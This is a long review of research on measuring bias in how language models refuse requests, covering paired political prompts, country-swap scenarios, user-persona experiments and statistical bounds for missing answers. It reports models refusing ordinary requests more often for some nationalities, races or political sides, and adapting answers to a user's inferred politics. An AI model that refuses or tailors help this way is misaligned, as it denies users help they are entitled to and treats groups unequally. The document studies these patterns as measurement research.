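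Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. They argue that some differences are correct; for example, the US military draft applies only to men. Their argument is about the content of answers, but a similar caution applies to refusals. A gap in refusal rates is a reason to compare the two groups on the same topics before concluding that the model is biased against one of them.

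### A refusal gap that seven tests missed

A gap in refusals can disappear before anyone measures bias, even when the questions are matched. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. The two sets of prompts differed only in nationality, so a difference in refusals could not come from one group getting more questions about a sensitive activity.

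The researchers used three small models: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. For one dataset, they asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person or having them look after children. For the other, they asked what someone should do in cases involving, for example, housing assistance or task assignments at work. Each dataset contained 360 replies, 120 from each model.

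A filter marked a reply as a refusal if it contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or if it was shorter than 50 characters. In the dataset about feelings, the filter removed 67 replies, and a hand check confirmed that 63 were refusals. The other four were real answers that included one of the phrases, and all four were about North Koreans. In the dataset about actions, the filter found 91 refusals.

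Llama produced every confirmed refusal. On feelings, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15 (95 percent interval 1.52 to 3.31). On actions, it refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07).

The filter's original search pattern missed 20 of Llama's refusals about North Koreans because they used a curly apostrophe in "can't". Without a correction, the filter would have counted 38 refusals for North Koreans and 33 for Americans, a ratio of 1.15, and the second gap would have almost disappeared. A reader could not have noticed the error from the final bias score.

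Kashif and colleagues then applied seven automated tests for bias. Two were word lists: Bias-Lexicon, which contains 2,122 terms associated with bias, and HurtLex, a dictionary of hateful words. The third was toxic-bert, a classifier trained on toxic comments. The other four were LLM judges, which read each reply with the scenario and decided whether the reply was biased.

The researchers first ran the tests with refusals excluded, as many bias audits do, and then with them included. In the table, a figure above 1 means a test found more bias in replies about North Koreans than about Americans. For the word lists, the figure compares average scores, and for the judges, it compares the share of replies they called biased.

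| Test | Feelings, refusals dropped | Feelings, refusals included | Actions, refusals dropped | Actions, refusals included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | none | none |

The table leaves out toxic-bert, which flagged no refusals, and two Gemma judges that labeled most replies biased regardless of content. The Mistral judge has no ratio for actions because it flagged nothing in that dataset.

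With the refusals dropped, three of the tests found more bias against North Koreans in the dataset about feelings. Including Llama's refusals lowered most of the ratios, even though the refusals were an additional difference in treatment, because the tests usually scored a polite refusal as unbiased.

The difference in refusal rates explains the size of the fall when refusals are scored as neutral. On feelings, the three models together answered 137 of 180 prompts about North Koreans and 160 of 180 about Americans. If every refusal counts as unbiased, the ratio is multiplied by 137/160, or 0.86. For the Llama judge, 2.38 × 0.86 is 2.04, almost exactly the 2.03 the researchers found. The group Llama refused more often therefore looked better treated than before.

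HurtLex was the only test whose ratio rose, and it rose because its software split "can't" into "can" and "t". The HurtLex dictionary contains "can", so every refusal matched. When the researchers deleted that entry, the ratios with refusals included fell to 0.77 and 0.97.

The Llama judge flagged 17 of the 154 refusals. In 10 of those cases it described the refusal itself as unequal service, but it applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans. Even a better judge could not detect which group the model refuses more often by reading one reply at a time, because that requires comparing refusals across groups.

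Llama's refusals do not by themselves prove bias against North Koreans. Kashif and colleagues point out that the model may have reacted to international sanctions on North Korea, which would be caution about a topic. The prompts described everyday situations, such as sharing a workplace, but naming a country can make an ordinary question political. Llama also refused a third of the prompts about Americans in one dataset and more than half in the other, so nationality was not the only trigger for refusals.

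Since only one of three models refused, the study can't show how common such gaps are. All three models are also small (4 to 8 billion parameters), and the researchers ran them in compressed form. The evidence about the seven tests is stronger than the evidence about why Llama refused, because the tests would have missed the gap whatever caused it.

### Measuring the gap directly

Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing each group's refusal rate next to the bias found in the remaining answers. They also suggest a separate category for replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer. In the dataset about feelings, 28 of the 160 answers about Americans began with a statement such as "as an AI", compared with 8 of the 137 about North Koreans. Hedging and refusing therefore affected different groups, and combining them in one category would have hidden part of each pattern.

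Vladimirova and colleagues propose a standard disclosure called a Fairness Card, which would state whether a study kept refusals, excluded them or scored them separately. One of their example cards, for an invented chatbot, measures the largest difference in refusal rate between any two groups that make up the same test:

refusal gap = max |P(refusal | group *g*) − P(refusal | group *h*)|

The requests must be the same apart from the group. In the example about Catholics and Buddhists, the gap is 0.48 if a researcher pools all the questions but zero within each topic.

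The example card flags a model when the gap exceeds 0.10, a threshold Vladimirova and colleagues offer only as an illustration. Llama's gaps in the North Korean study were well above it, at 0.38 for feelings and 0.42 for actions. The gap was larger for actions, but the ratio was larger for feelings, at 2.15 compared with 1.76. Llama refused 55 percent of the prompts about Americans in the actions dataset, so the ratio for actions could not have exceeded 1.82 even if it had refused every prompt about North Koreans. Reporting both refusal rates lets readers calculate the gap or the ratio.

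The largest gap between groups' refusal rates also grows by chance as a study adds groups. Suppose a model refuses 10 percent of prompts for each of ten groups, and a researcher tests each group with 50 prompts. The highest and lowest observed rates will typically differ by about 13 percentage points, enough to flag the model as biased even though it treats every group alike. With 500 prompts per group, the typical difference falls to about 4 points. A fixed threshold therefore means little without the sample size and a margin of error.

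An overall refusal rate doesn't show whether a model treats both versions of a prompt alike. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models on paired versions of prompts about international conflicts. Two of them, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B, had almost the same rate of full refusal, at 21 and 22 percent. But GPT-OSS-120B fully refused only one version of a pair 3.8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for Qwen3.5-122B.

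## Holding the topic fixed while changing the side or the user

A model that is cautious about gun control should refuse to write an essay for stricter gun laws about as often as it refuses to write one against them. If it refuses one much more often than the other, the topic can't explain the difference, because both essays are about guns. To hold the topic fixed, some researchers send paired prompts, which share a topic but favour opposite political sides. Others keep the request the same and change what the model knows about the user.

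### What a pair of prompts can show

Each pair has four possible outcomes.

| Left-leaning request | Right-leaning request | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | Answered | No difference in refusals, though one answer may be better |
| Refused | Refused | Caution about the topic or the task |
| Refused | Answered | Worse treatment of the left |
| Answered | Refused | Worse treatment of the right |

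A model's refusal rate for left-leaning requests is the share of pairs where it refused both requests, plus the share where it refused only the left-leaning one. The rate for right-leaning requests also includes the share where it refused both, so subtracting one rate from the other cancels that share and removes the effect of topic-driven caution.

Suppose three models each receive 100 pairs and refuse 20 of the 200 requests.

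| Model | Refused both | Refused only left | Refused only right | Overall refusal rate | Gap between sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 percent | 0 |
| E | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 percent | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 percent | 20 points |

Model F refuses a fifth of right-leaning requests and no left-leaning ones. Model D avoids certain topics whichever side the user wants help with. Model E may favour the left on some topics and the right on others, or its refusals may be random. A model that refused 10 percent of requests at random would refuse exactly one of the two requests in about 18 percent of pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). One lopsided pair is therefore weak evidence of bias, and researchers need many pairs or repeated runs to find a consistent direction.

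Two refusals can also pass as even-handed. If both replies are "I can't help with that", a judge should rate them as equally helpful. Model D would then pass on all 100 pairs if its other answers were equally good. A test of even-handedness needs a separate count of refusals to distinguish Model D from a model that helped everyone.

Few developers publish the share of pairs in which a model refused only one side, but the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) includes it. The report describes 556 matched sets of prompts and gives a political "refusal-mismatch rate" of 1.2 percent, the second lowest of eight models. That figure is more informative than an overall refusal rate, but it does not show which side the model refused more often.

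### Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests

Anthropic's test has 1,350 pairs, one for each combination of 150 topics in American politics and nine types of task, such as arguing for a position, writing a story or assessing evidence. For each pair, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, decided whether the first reply was better, the second was better, or the two were similarly helpful. A pair counted as even-handed if the judge gave "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5.

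According to Anthropic's technical notes, the judge compared arguments by their evidence and persuasiveness, stories by their originality and execution, and explanations by their coverage, clarity and accuracy. A pair could therefore fail even if the model completed both tasks.

Anthropic also scored, separately, how often replies acknowledged opposing perspectives, for example by adding counterarguments to an essay, and how often they were refusals. The judge rated each reply on both measures, and Anthropic then averaged the ratings across the pair. Readers cannot tell from an average whether the model refused the Democratic request or the Republican one, which is the information that makes pairs useful for studying refusals. The prompts are public, however, so anyone who reruns the test can count the four outcomes.

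In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 on 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94 percent. GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 66 percent. Llama 4 Maverick refused most often, at 9 percent, while Grok 4 hardly ever refused. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

OpenAI's test, published a month earlier, has five prompts for each of 100 topics: a mild and an emotionally charged one for each side, and a neutral one. Researchers can compare charged prompts from opposite sides, which helps to separate the effect of a prompt's politics from that of its tone. OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones.

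The five prompts on a topic ask different questions. On immigration, one asks why conservatives oppose immigrants from the southern border, and another asks for the biggest costs of an open border. If a model refused one of these, the reason could be the particular question rather than the side the question favoured. OpenAI's judge also scored each reply on its own, without comparing it with the reply to the opposite prompt.

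Refusal is one of five faults, along with dismissing the user's view, amplifying it and two others, that contribute to a final score between 0 and 1, where 1 is very biased. A refusal counts only if the Model Spec gives no valid reason for it, so the judge must decide whether each refusal was justified. OpenAI reports that unjustified refusals were rare and that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3. It gives results by type of prompt and by type of fault, but doesn't report refusals separately for liberal and conservative prompts.

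### Results from 2026

Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's pairs on newer models in May 2026, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. They also tested a small open model, Qwen3-14B, before and after training it to treat the two sides alike. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refusals | Replies with opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91 | 8 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90 | 1 | 37 |
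| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90 | 3 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82 | 7 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 82 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 98 | 0 | 43 |

The top three models are almost equally even-handed, but Gemini refused 8 percent of the time, eight times as often as GPT-5.5. A pair should fail if the model helps one side and refuses the other, and only 9 percent of Gemini's pairs failed. If the 8 percent is a share of individual replies, one-sided refusals can account for at most 4.5 points of it, half the share of pairs that failed. Gemini must then have refused both requests in at least 3.5 percent of pairs.

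The same reasoning shows that most of Grok 4.3's failed pairs involved no refusal. Its refusal rate of 10 percent can affect at most 20 percent of pairs, but 47 percent of its pairs failed. So in at least 27 percent of pairs, Grok answered both requests and the judge still preferred one answer.

A high score on these pairs does not mean that a model's own opinions are balanced. GPT-5.5 can write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one of them when someone asks a political question directly. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a *Washington Post* investigation in which GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers of six leading models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 percent of the time.

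### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues used two measures to keep a model from appearing fair by being equally evasive with everyone. Sentiment consistency is how similar the model's framing and tone are for opposing subjects. Helpfulness consistency is how consistently it gives direct, substantial help on both. A model that hedges every political answer scores well on sentiment consistency but badly on helpfulness consistency, while a model that enthusiastically argues whatever the user wants does the reverse.

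Their own test has 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. The model had to explain or argue that each subject was good, bad, right and wrong. Each request had five wordings, which produced 1,000 pairs of requests.

They then trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 other prompts. For half of these, the reward depended on how helpful the reply was, and for the rest it was a balance score multiplied by a helpfulness score. A useless reply therefore received no reward however balanced it was, and a noncommittal reply received little. They argue that training for balance alone would have taught the model to hedge and refuse.

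Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and helpfulness consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. No leading model in the study scored as high on either measure. On Anthropic's pairs, which were worded quite differently from the training prompts, refusals fell from 4 percent to zero and even-handedness rose by 16 points. The share of replies with opposing perspectives also rose slightly, so the model did not stop refusing simply by dropping its caveats.

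The result shows that a developer can reduce refusals and unequal treatment together, at least in one small model. The training concerned help with a stated position, so the result may not apply when a user asks the model for its own view on abortion.

Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the standing instructions on political neutrality that Anthropic uses on its chat website. Sentiment consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent because many fully helpful replies became only partly helpful. Anyone who measured only sentiment would have concluded that the instructions made Claude fairer and missed the loss of helpfulness.

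Several of the 50 pairs concern lifestyle more than policy, including veganism versus the carnivore diet, meditation versus prayer, and the grocery chain Whole Foods versus the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. Phan and colleagues associate one subject in each pair with the left and the other with the right. Comparing refusals on these pairs with refusals on abortion or gun control would test whether models become cautious about a lifestyle once it has political associations.

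### Swapping the countries in a conflict

*Poli-Bias* used pairs of scenarios that differ only in names. In one scenario, the armed forces of Russia bomb an apartment building in 2028 to kill one suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. The second version swaps Russia and Ukraine and keeps everything else, including the invented town of Eastville. Models had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the attacker or argue the target's case.

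The study covered seven models with publicly available weights and 800 pairs per model. In 600 of these pairs, the two countries were in conflict or had serious political tensions. The other 200 were controls that used either countries without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany, or fictional ones, such as Estrygon and Barataria. The controls are needed because two long answers always differ somewhat, so a model may treat even Estrygon and Barataria unequally, for reasons other than politics.

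Claude Opus 4.5 scored each pair from 0 (no inconsistency) to 15 across five kinds of unequal treatment, such as loaded language and blame. All seven models were more inconsistent on the real disputes than on the controls, by between 0.50 points (Gemma 4) and 2.11 points (Qwen3.5-122B). A further check changed only the opening sentence of a prompt, not the countries. Swapping the countries produced more inconsistency than this rewording did, by 1.24 points for the real disputes and 0.57 points for the controls.

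The table shows results for the four models that fully refused more than a tenth of the prompts on real disputes. The column for pairs refused in both versions can be calculated from the other two refusal columns. The last column excludes every pair with a full or partial refusal.

| Model | Replies refused in full (%) | Pairs with only one version refused in full (%) | Pairs with both versions refused in full (%) | Score, all pairs | Score, no refusals |
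|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1 | 3.8 | 19.2 | 2.87 | 2.98 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3 | 7.9 | 16.4 | 4.95 | 4.56 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 22.2 | 18.0 | 13.2 | 4.96 | 3.56 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10.6 | 12.2 | 4.5 | 4.16 | 3.79 |

GPT-OSS-120B usually refused both versions of a scenario or neither, as expected if the topic drives its caution. Qwen3.5-122B's decision often changed when the countries' names changed. Some of its one-sided cases may differ only in degree, because a pair also counts as one-sided if the model refused one version fully and the other partly.

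Refusals raised Qwen3.5-122B's bias score and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's. When refusals are excluded, Qwen3.5-122B's score falls by 1.4 points, since a refusal for only one country counts as unequal treatment. GPT-OSS-120B's score rises slightly because matching refusals for both countries count as consistent treatment. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest bias score of the seven models, partly because it declined to help in many of the hardest cases.

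Qwen3.5-122B had the highest score when refusals were included and the third lowest when they were not. But the second ranking is unreliable, because leaving out refusals removes different scenarios for each model. Scores without refusals are better for comparing a model with itself.

### When the two requests are not equally reasonable

A pair of requests is a fair test of bias only if a sensible assistant would treat both alike. Suppose one user wants an essay arguing that humans are the main cause of climate change, and another wants one arguing that they are not. A model that declines only the second may do so because the claim is inaccurate rather than because of its politics. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that models trained for factual accuracy can appear biased when the facts favour one side of a dispute.

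Anthropic's standard allows this, since it asks Claude to argue for "most" viewpoints, not all. But Anthropic's published results average every pair equally, so a reader can't separate pairs on contested topics from pairs where the evidence favours one side.

Some of Phan and colleagues' pairs are also uneven. One sets "systemic racism", which they label left-coded, against "rugged individualism". Combining the subjects with the wordings produces a request to argue that systemic racism is good. A model that declined that request but praised rugged individualism would seem to treat the left worse, although hardly anyone on the left would want that essay. The problem is less serious for pairs such as regulation and deregulation, where each side wants arguments for its own policy and against the other.

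Swapping names does not guarantee equivalent requests either. A model that has information about both countries may treat one version of a scenario as plausible and the other as absurd. In *Poli-Bias*, Qwen3.5-122B disputed the facts or a country's status in one version but not the other in 22.3 percent of pairs. The larger Qwen model did so in 14.2 percent, and the other five models in at most 2.8 percent.

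The researchers tested this explanation by telling models to assume every stated fact was accurate, which made both Qwen models and MiniMax-M2.7 more consistent. Moving the scenarios to 2023, a year the models had learned about in training, made Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.7 less consistent. Part of the unequal treatment therefore seems to come from how believable a scenario is. Users still receive unequal help, but a developer would fix this by training the model to accept hypothetical cases rather than by correcting a preference for one country.

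Disputes over statehood explain only some of the results. Without the pairs for Israel and Palestine, China and Taiwan, and Serbia and Kosovo, all seven models still scored higher on real disputes than on controls. A more direct check would be to have people rate how plausible both versions are before any model receives them. The researchers leave this to future work.

### Changing the user instead of the request

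*Framing the Narrative* kept the questions the same and changed the user. It used 2,700 invented biographies that varied the user's political ideology, race, gender, age and education. After each biography, the model had to answer survey questions on up to ten political topics, using a five-point scale. Because every kind of user asked the same questions, a gap between users could not come from the mix of topics or from one user's questions being more reasonable than another's.

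Topic had a large effect on refusal rates. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72 percent of the questions on abortion but only 4.5 percent of those on Gaza and 2.5 percent of those on Ukraine. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-6 Luna also refused questions on abortion most often, at 30 percent and 17 percent respectively. The older Llama 3.1 8B refused questions on Gaza most often, at 59 percent. All these topics are political and contested, so neither trait predicts which ones a given model will avoid.

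The user's stated ideology mattered as well. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model refused on its first attempt.

| Model | Liberal user | Politically neutral user | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2 | 33.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.1 | 7.0 | 13.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2 | 11.9 | 25.5 |

The two Llama models refused conservative users more often than liberal users on every topic. On Gaza, for example, Llama 3.1 8B refused conservative users 64.9 percent of the time and liberal users 50.1 percent.

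Llama 3.1 8B treated neutral users almost exactly like conservatives, so its gap is better described as a greater tendency to answer liberals. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused neutral users least. Stating either ideology made a refusal more likely, and being conservative raised the rate much more. In Timoneda's experiment, the larger Claude Opus 4.8 was instead most likely to answer strong conservatives on abortion, so results for one Claude model may not hold for another.

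The user's race also affected refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused users described as Indigenous 43 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 percent for every other racial group. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused White users most often.

Counting only refusals would have missed a 10-point gap between conservative and liberal users of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The model refused 5.4 percent of questions on the first attempt, and no user trait changed that rate by more than 5 points. But 41 percent of its questions had no usable rating even after several attempts, mostly because the model gave an overview of the issue without choosing a number. The share was 47 percent for questions from conservatives and 37 percent for those from liberals.

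Missing answers can also distort estimates of how far a model adapts its views to the user. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.62 points on the five-point scale. When the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered for otherwise identical liberal and conservative users, the gap was 0.58, so uneven refusals had little effect on the comparable answers. When they filled in the missing answers with the most extreme values in each direction, the possible gap ranged from −0.05 to 1.15, so the refused answers could in principle have cancelled the difference. Llama 4 Scout had fewer missing answers, and its smallest possible gap was 0.77 points.

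An anonymous user may not be a neutral baseline. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that models tended to predict that an unidentified person wanted the answer associated with Democrats. Telling six models that the person was a conservative Republican moved their answers right by 0.060 to 0.092 on the study's scale. A progressive identity moved them left by only 0.003 to 0.017, perhaps because their default answers already reflected a similar assumption. The figures measure answers, not refusals, but the same assumption could affect both. Comparing liberals with conservatives directly is safer than comparing either group with an anonymous user.

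### Taste as a political signal

An early study changed both the user and the side of the request. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) gave GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, short introductions from invented users followed by sensitive requests. It counted replies such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" as refusals, as well as changes of subject. The table shows the percentage of political requests that the model refused.

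| Request | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| For a conservative position | 44 | 76 |
| For a liberal position | 68 | 40 |

The model refused 72 percent of requests that conflicted with the user's politics and only 42 percent of those that agreed with them. The researchers would have missed most of this pattern if they had changed only the user's politics or only the request's. Averaged over both kinds of request, the model refused conservatives 56 percent of the time and liberals 58 percent. Averaged over both kinds of user, it refused 60 percent of conservative requests and 54 percent of liberal ones. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only requests that the model had refused for some trial users and answered for others.

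Li, Chen and Saphra also introduced users as fans of American football teams, without stating their politics. For each fan, they compared the pattern of refusals across all requests with the patterns for openly conservative and openly liberal users:

score = correlation with the conservative pattern − correlation with the liberal pattern

A higher score means the model treated the fan more like a conservative. Across teams, the score correlated at 0.42 with how Republican each team's real fans were. The model apparently inferred users' politics from the team they supported and changed what it would help with.

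The evidence is weaker than the statistic alone makes it look. ChatGPT wrote the introductions, which could include clues besides the team. One fan of the Minnesota Vikings also mentioned coming from the Midwest, and the model may have reacted to the region rather than the team. A correlation of 0.42 also leaves most of the variation between teams unexplained, and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Even so, the result is a warning for researchers who use small talk about hobbies as a neutral opening to a political question.

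### Developers as graders of their own models

Anthropic used a Claude model to grade Claude and its competitors, and OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade itself and OpenAI's earlier models. A model could give higher grades to replies that resemble its own. A developer can also define fairness to match what it already trains its models to do, and using a different grader would not correct that.

Anthropic's results do not show obvious favouritism, since Claude ranked its own versions below Gemini and Grok. More recently, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 95 percent, while Phan and colleagues measured 90 percent a month later with a different judge. The website's standing instructions may account for some of that gap, so the gap is not clear evidence that Anthropic graded itself generously.

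Larger differences are just as hard to interpret. Grok 4 scored 96 percent in Anthropic's test, and Grok 4.3 scored 53 percent in the later one. The model version and the judge both changed, and Anthropic had run Grok 4 with xAI's own standing instructions. The change of judge may explain little of the drop, because the scores were broadly similar when Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of its results. But that check did not cover Grok 4.3 or the later judge, GPT-5.5.

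Outside researchers have interests and blind spots too. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as a judge while ranking it against other models, and the model they had trained came first. They reduced the risk of bias by using a different judge in training and by including prompts written by Anthropic.

*Poli-Bias* has the stronger safeguards. Its main judge was an Anthropic model, and the study tested no Anthropic models. A second judge from another company scored every model 1.5 to 2.2 points higher but ranked them in nearly the same order. Hiding the countries' names from the main judge barely changed its scores. Two people also graded 50 pairs without seeing the judges' verdicts. On the half chosen at random, the main judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other.

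## Statistical models that treat refusal as an outcome

Conditional lean describes only the answers a model gives, and those may differ from the ones it withholds. Economists call this a selection problem. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 questions about abortion and takes the liberal side each time. Researchers cannot tell from those ten answers whether it would have taken the same side on the other 90 or whether it declined exactly the questions on which it would have been conservative.

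Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, studied whether Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised hourly wages. Applicants were randomly split into a group that could enrol and a group that could not. But only people with jobs have wages, and the programme also changed how many people had jobs. Comparing the wages of employed people in the two groups could therefore mislead, even though the full groups were alike at the start. Researchers who compare a model's answers to liberals and conservatives have the same problem if a user's politics affects whether the model answers.

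Selective refusal can also distort a simple count of votes. Mistral's model refused 42 percent of the Swiss referendum questions in their short Romansh versions, and according to Barmettler this inflated its share of yes votes. Because the missing votes could have been yes or no, its yes rate across all 48 referenda could lie anywhere in a range 42 percentage points wide.

Sending more prompts does not reduce the uncertainty caused by refusals if the model keeps refusing at the same rate. Dominitz and Manski (2025) make this point about surveys in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. In their example, fewer than 1.4 percent of people responded to an election poll, and 54.4 percent of respondents supported one candidate. If the pollster knows nothing about the people who did not respond, the candidate's true support could be anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent.

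Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that people who don't respond resemble those who do. Researchers who drop a model's refusals make a similar assumption. Dominitz and Manski warn that stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions but less credible ones.

### A two-stage item response model

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates people's ability and the difficulty of test questions from the same set of answers. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to political statements. The first stage models whether a language model avoids responding to a statement, and the second estimates the political lean of the remaining answers.

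In the first stage, the probability that a model avoids a statement is

exp(α(θ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β)))

where

- θ is the model's general tendency to avoid statements,
- β is the value of θ at which a model avoids this particular statement half the time, so a low β marks a statement that models readily avoid, and
- α is how sharply avoidance rises as θ passes β.

Suppose a model has a θ of 1 and every question has an α of 1. If a question about abortion has a β of −1, the model avoids it 88 percent of the time. If a question about pizza has a β of 3, the model avoids it 12 percent of the time. With an α of 2, the figures would be 98 and 2 percent.

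This formula separates a model's general reluctance from the effect of the questions, which an overall refusal rate combines. In a benchmark with both political and lifestyle questions, the difference in β between the two kinds of question would measure how much a model's caution depends on the topic.

However, the formula assumes that a model with a higher θ is more likely to avoid any given question. In *Framing the Narrative*, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused questions on abortion more often than Llama 3.1 8B did, but it refused questions on Gaza far less often. A single value of θ for each model cannot reproduce both results, so a realistic version would need separate values of θ for different topics.

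The second stage uses only the statements that a model answered. It treats responses as ordered steps, for example from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and estimates the model's position on a left-right scale. Because it accounts for differences between statements, a model that answered only mild statements would not automatically look moderate.

The second stage can't correct for selection within a single statement, though. If a model answers a statement in 10 of 100 runs and agrees each time, the estimate reflects only those 10 agreements, regardless of what the model would have answered in the other 90 runs.

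Wachter and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, and versions of each that they had trained to take left-wing or right-wing positions. They gave the six models 105 statements and ran each model 105 times. ChatGPT 3.5 avoided 92.55 percent of the statements and Llama avoided 55.02 percent, while the partisan versions avoided between 0.4 and 12.6 percent. The two original models are long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current assistants.

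The argument based on them is still common. Wachter and colleagues concluded that standard models often avoid political statements rather than show bias, which would contradict earlier studies. In the version they published at a workshop in July 2025, they were more cautious and said only that the avoidance calls the earlier claims into question.

That caution is justified because ChatGPT 3.5 gave about 820 answers out of a possible 11,025, assuming every run covered every statement. Its users would have read few political opinions, but the missing answers could have leaned left, right or neither way. The partisan versions can't show how it would have answered, because their extra training changed both how often they answered and which side they took.

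The scores for the remaining answers are relative to the partisan versions, so a score halfway between the two isn't necessarily neutral. If the left-wing version were more extreme than the right-wing one, the halfway point would be left of centre. The 630 runs also came from only six models, whereas tests of this kind usually draw on many different people. Wachter and colleagues describe their work as a pilot study.

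### Worst-case bounds

Another approach makes no assumption about the missing answers and calculates how much they could change the average. Suppose a model's answers average *m* on a scale from 0 to 10, and it refuses a share *r* of the questions. If every refused answer would have been a 0, the average over all questions is (1 − *r*)*m*. If every one would have been a 10, it is (1 − *r*)*m* + 10*r*. The true average must lie between the two.

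If a model's answers average 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 and it refuses 10 percent of the questions, its average over all questions could be anywhere from 5.4 to 6.4, depending on how it would have answered the rest. If it refuses 90 percent, the average could be anywhere from 0.6 to 9.6, which is almost the whole scale. Scoring each refusal as a neutral 5 selects one value from each range, 5.9 in the first case and 5.1 in the second.

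The range is always 10*r* points wide, however many prompts the researcher sends. The range for the gap between two groups of users is as wide as the two groups' ranges combined. If a model refuses 10 percent of liberals and 24 percent of conservatives, the range for the gap is 1 + 2.4 = 3.4 points wide.

*Framing the Narrative* reports a gap of 0.679 points on a five-point scale between GPT-6 Luna's answers to liberal and conservative users. The model answered nearly everything, so the worst-case range for this gap was only 0.676 to 0.682. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 0.468 points but many more missing answers, and its worst-case range was −0.199 to 1.108. Its apparent tendency to agree with the user could therefore have disappeared or reversed, depending on what the missing answers would have been.

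Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful because they allow for extremes, such as a model that would have given every refused liberal a 0 and every refused conservative a 10. Dominitz and Manski describe a compromise in which the researcher limits how far the missing answers can differ from the observed ones. If the average refused answer is assumed to be within 2 points of the average given answer, the range in the example with 90 percent refused narrows from 0.6–9.6 to 4.2–7.8, but the researcher has to justify the 2-point limit.

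### Lee bounds

Lee's method narrows the range by making an assumption about which cases are missing rather than about their values. Suppose a model has ten conversations about abortion with liberal users and ten with conservative users, and we score its answers from 0 (illegal) to 10 (legal).

| User | Answers | Number refused | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 | 7.0 |
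| Conservative | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 3.5 |

The gap between the average answers is 3.5 points. Lee's assumption, called monotonicity, is that a change in the user's politics can add answers or remove them, but not both. In this example, the model would have answered all four of the conservative conversations if the users had been liberal. Only one of the five answers to liberals is therefore extra, in the sense that a conservative would not have received it. The share of extra answers is the difference between the two answer rates divided by the higher rate:

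(0.5 − 0.4) ÷ 0.5 = 20 percent

Nobody can tell which answer is the extra one, so the researcher tries both extremes. Removing the 9 lowers the liberal average to 6.5 and the gap to 3.0. Removing the 5 raises the average to 7.5 and the gap to 4.0. For conversations that the model would answer whichever side the user was on, the gap must lie between 3.0 and 4.0. For all conversations, including those the model would always refuse, the worst-case range is −3.9 to 7.1.

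In the Job Corps study, worst-case bounds on the programme's effect after four years ran from −0.75 to 0.80 on a logarithmic wage scale, so the effect could have been a very large loss or a very large gain. Lee used trimming to narrow the bounds and could reject wage losses larger than 3.7 percent and gains larger than 11.2 percent.

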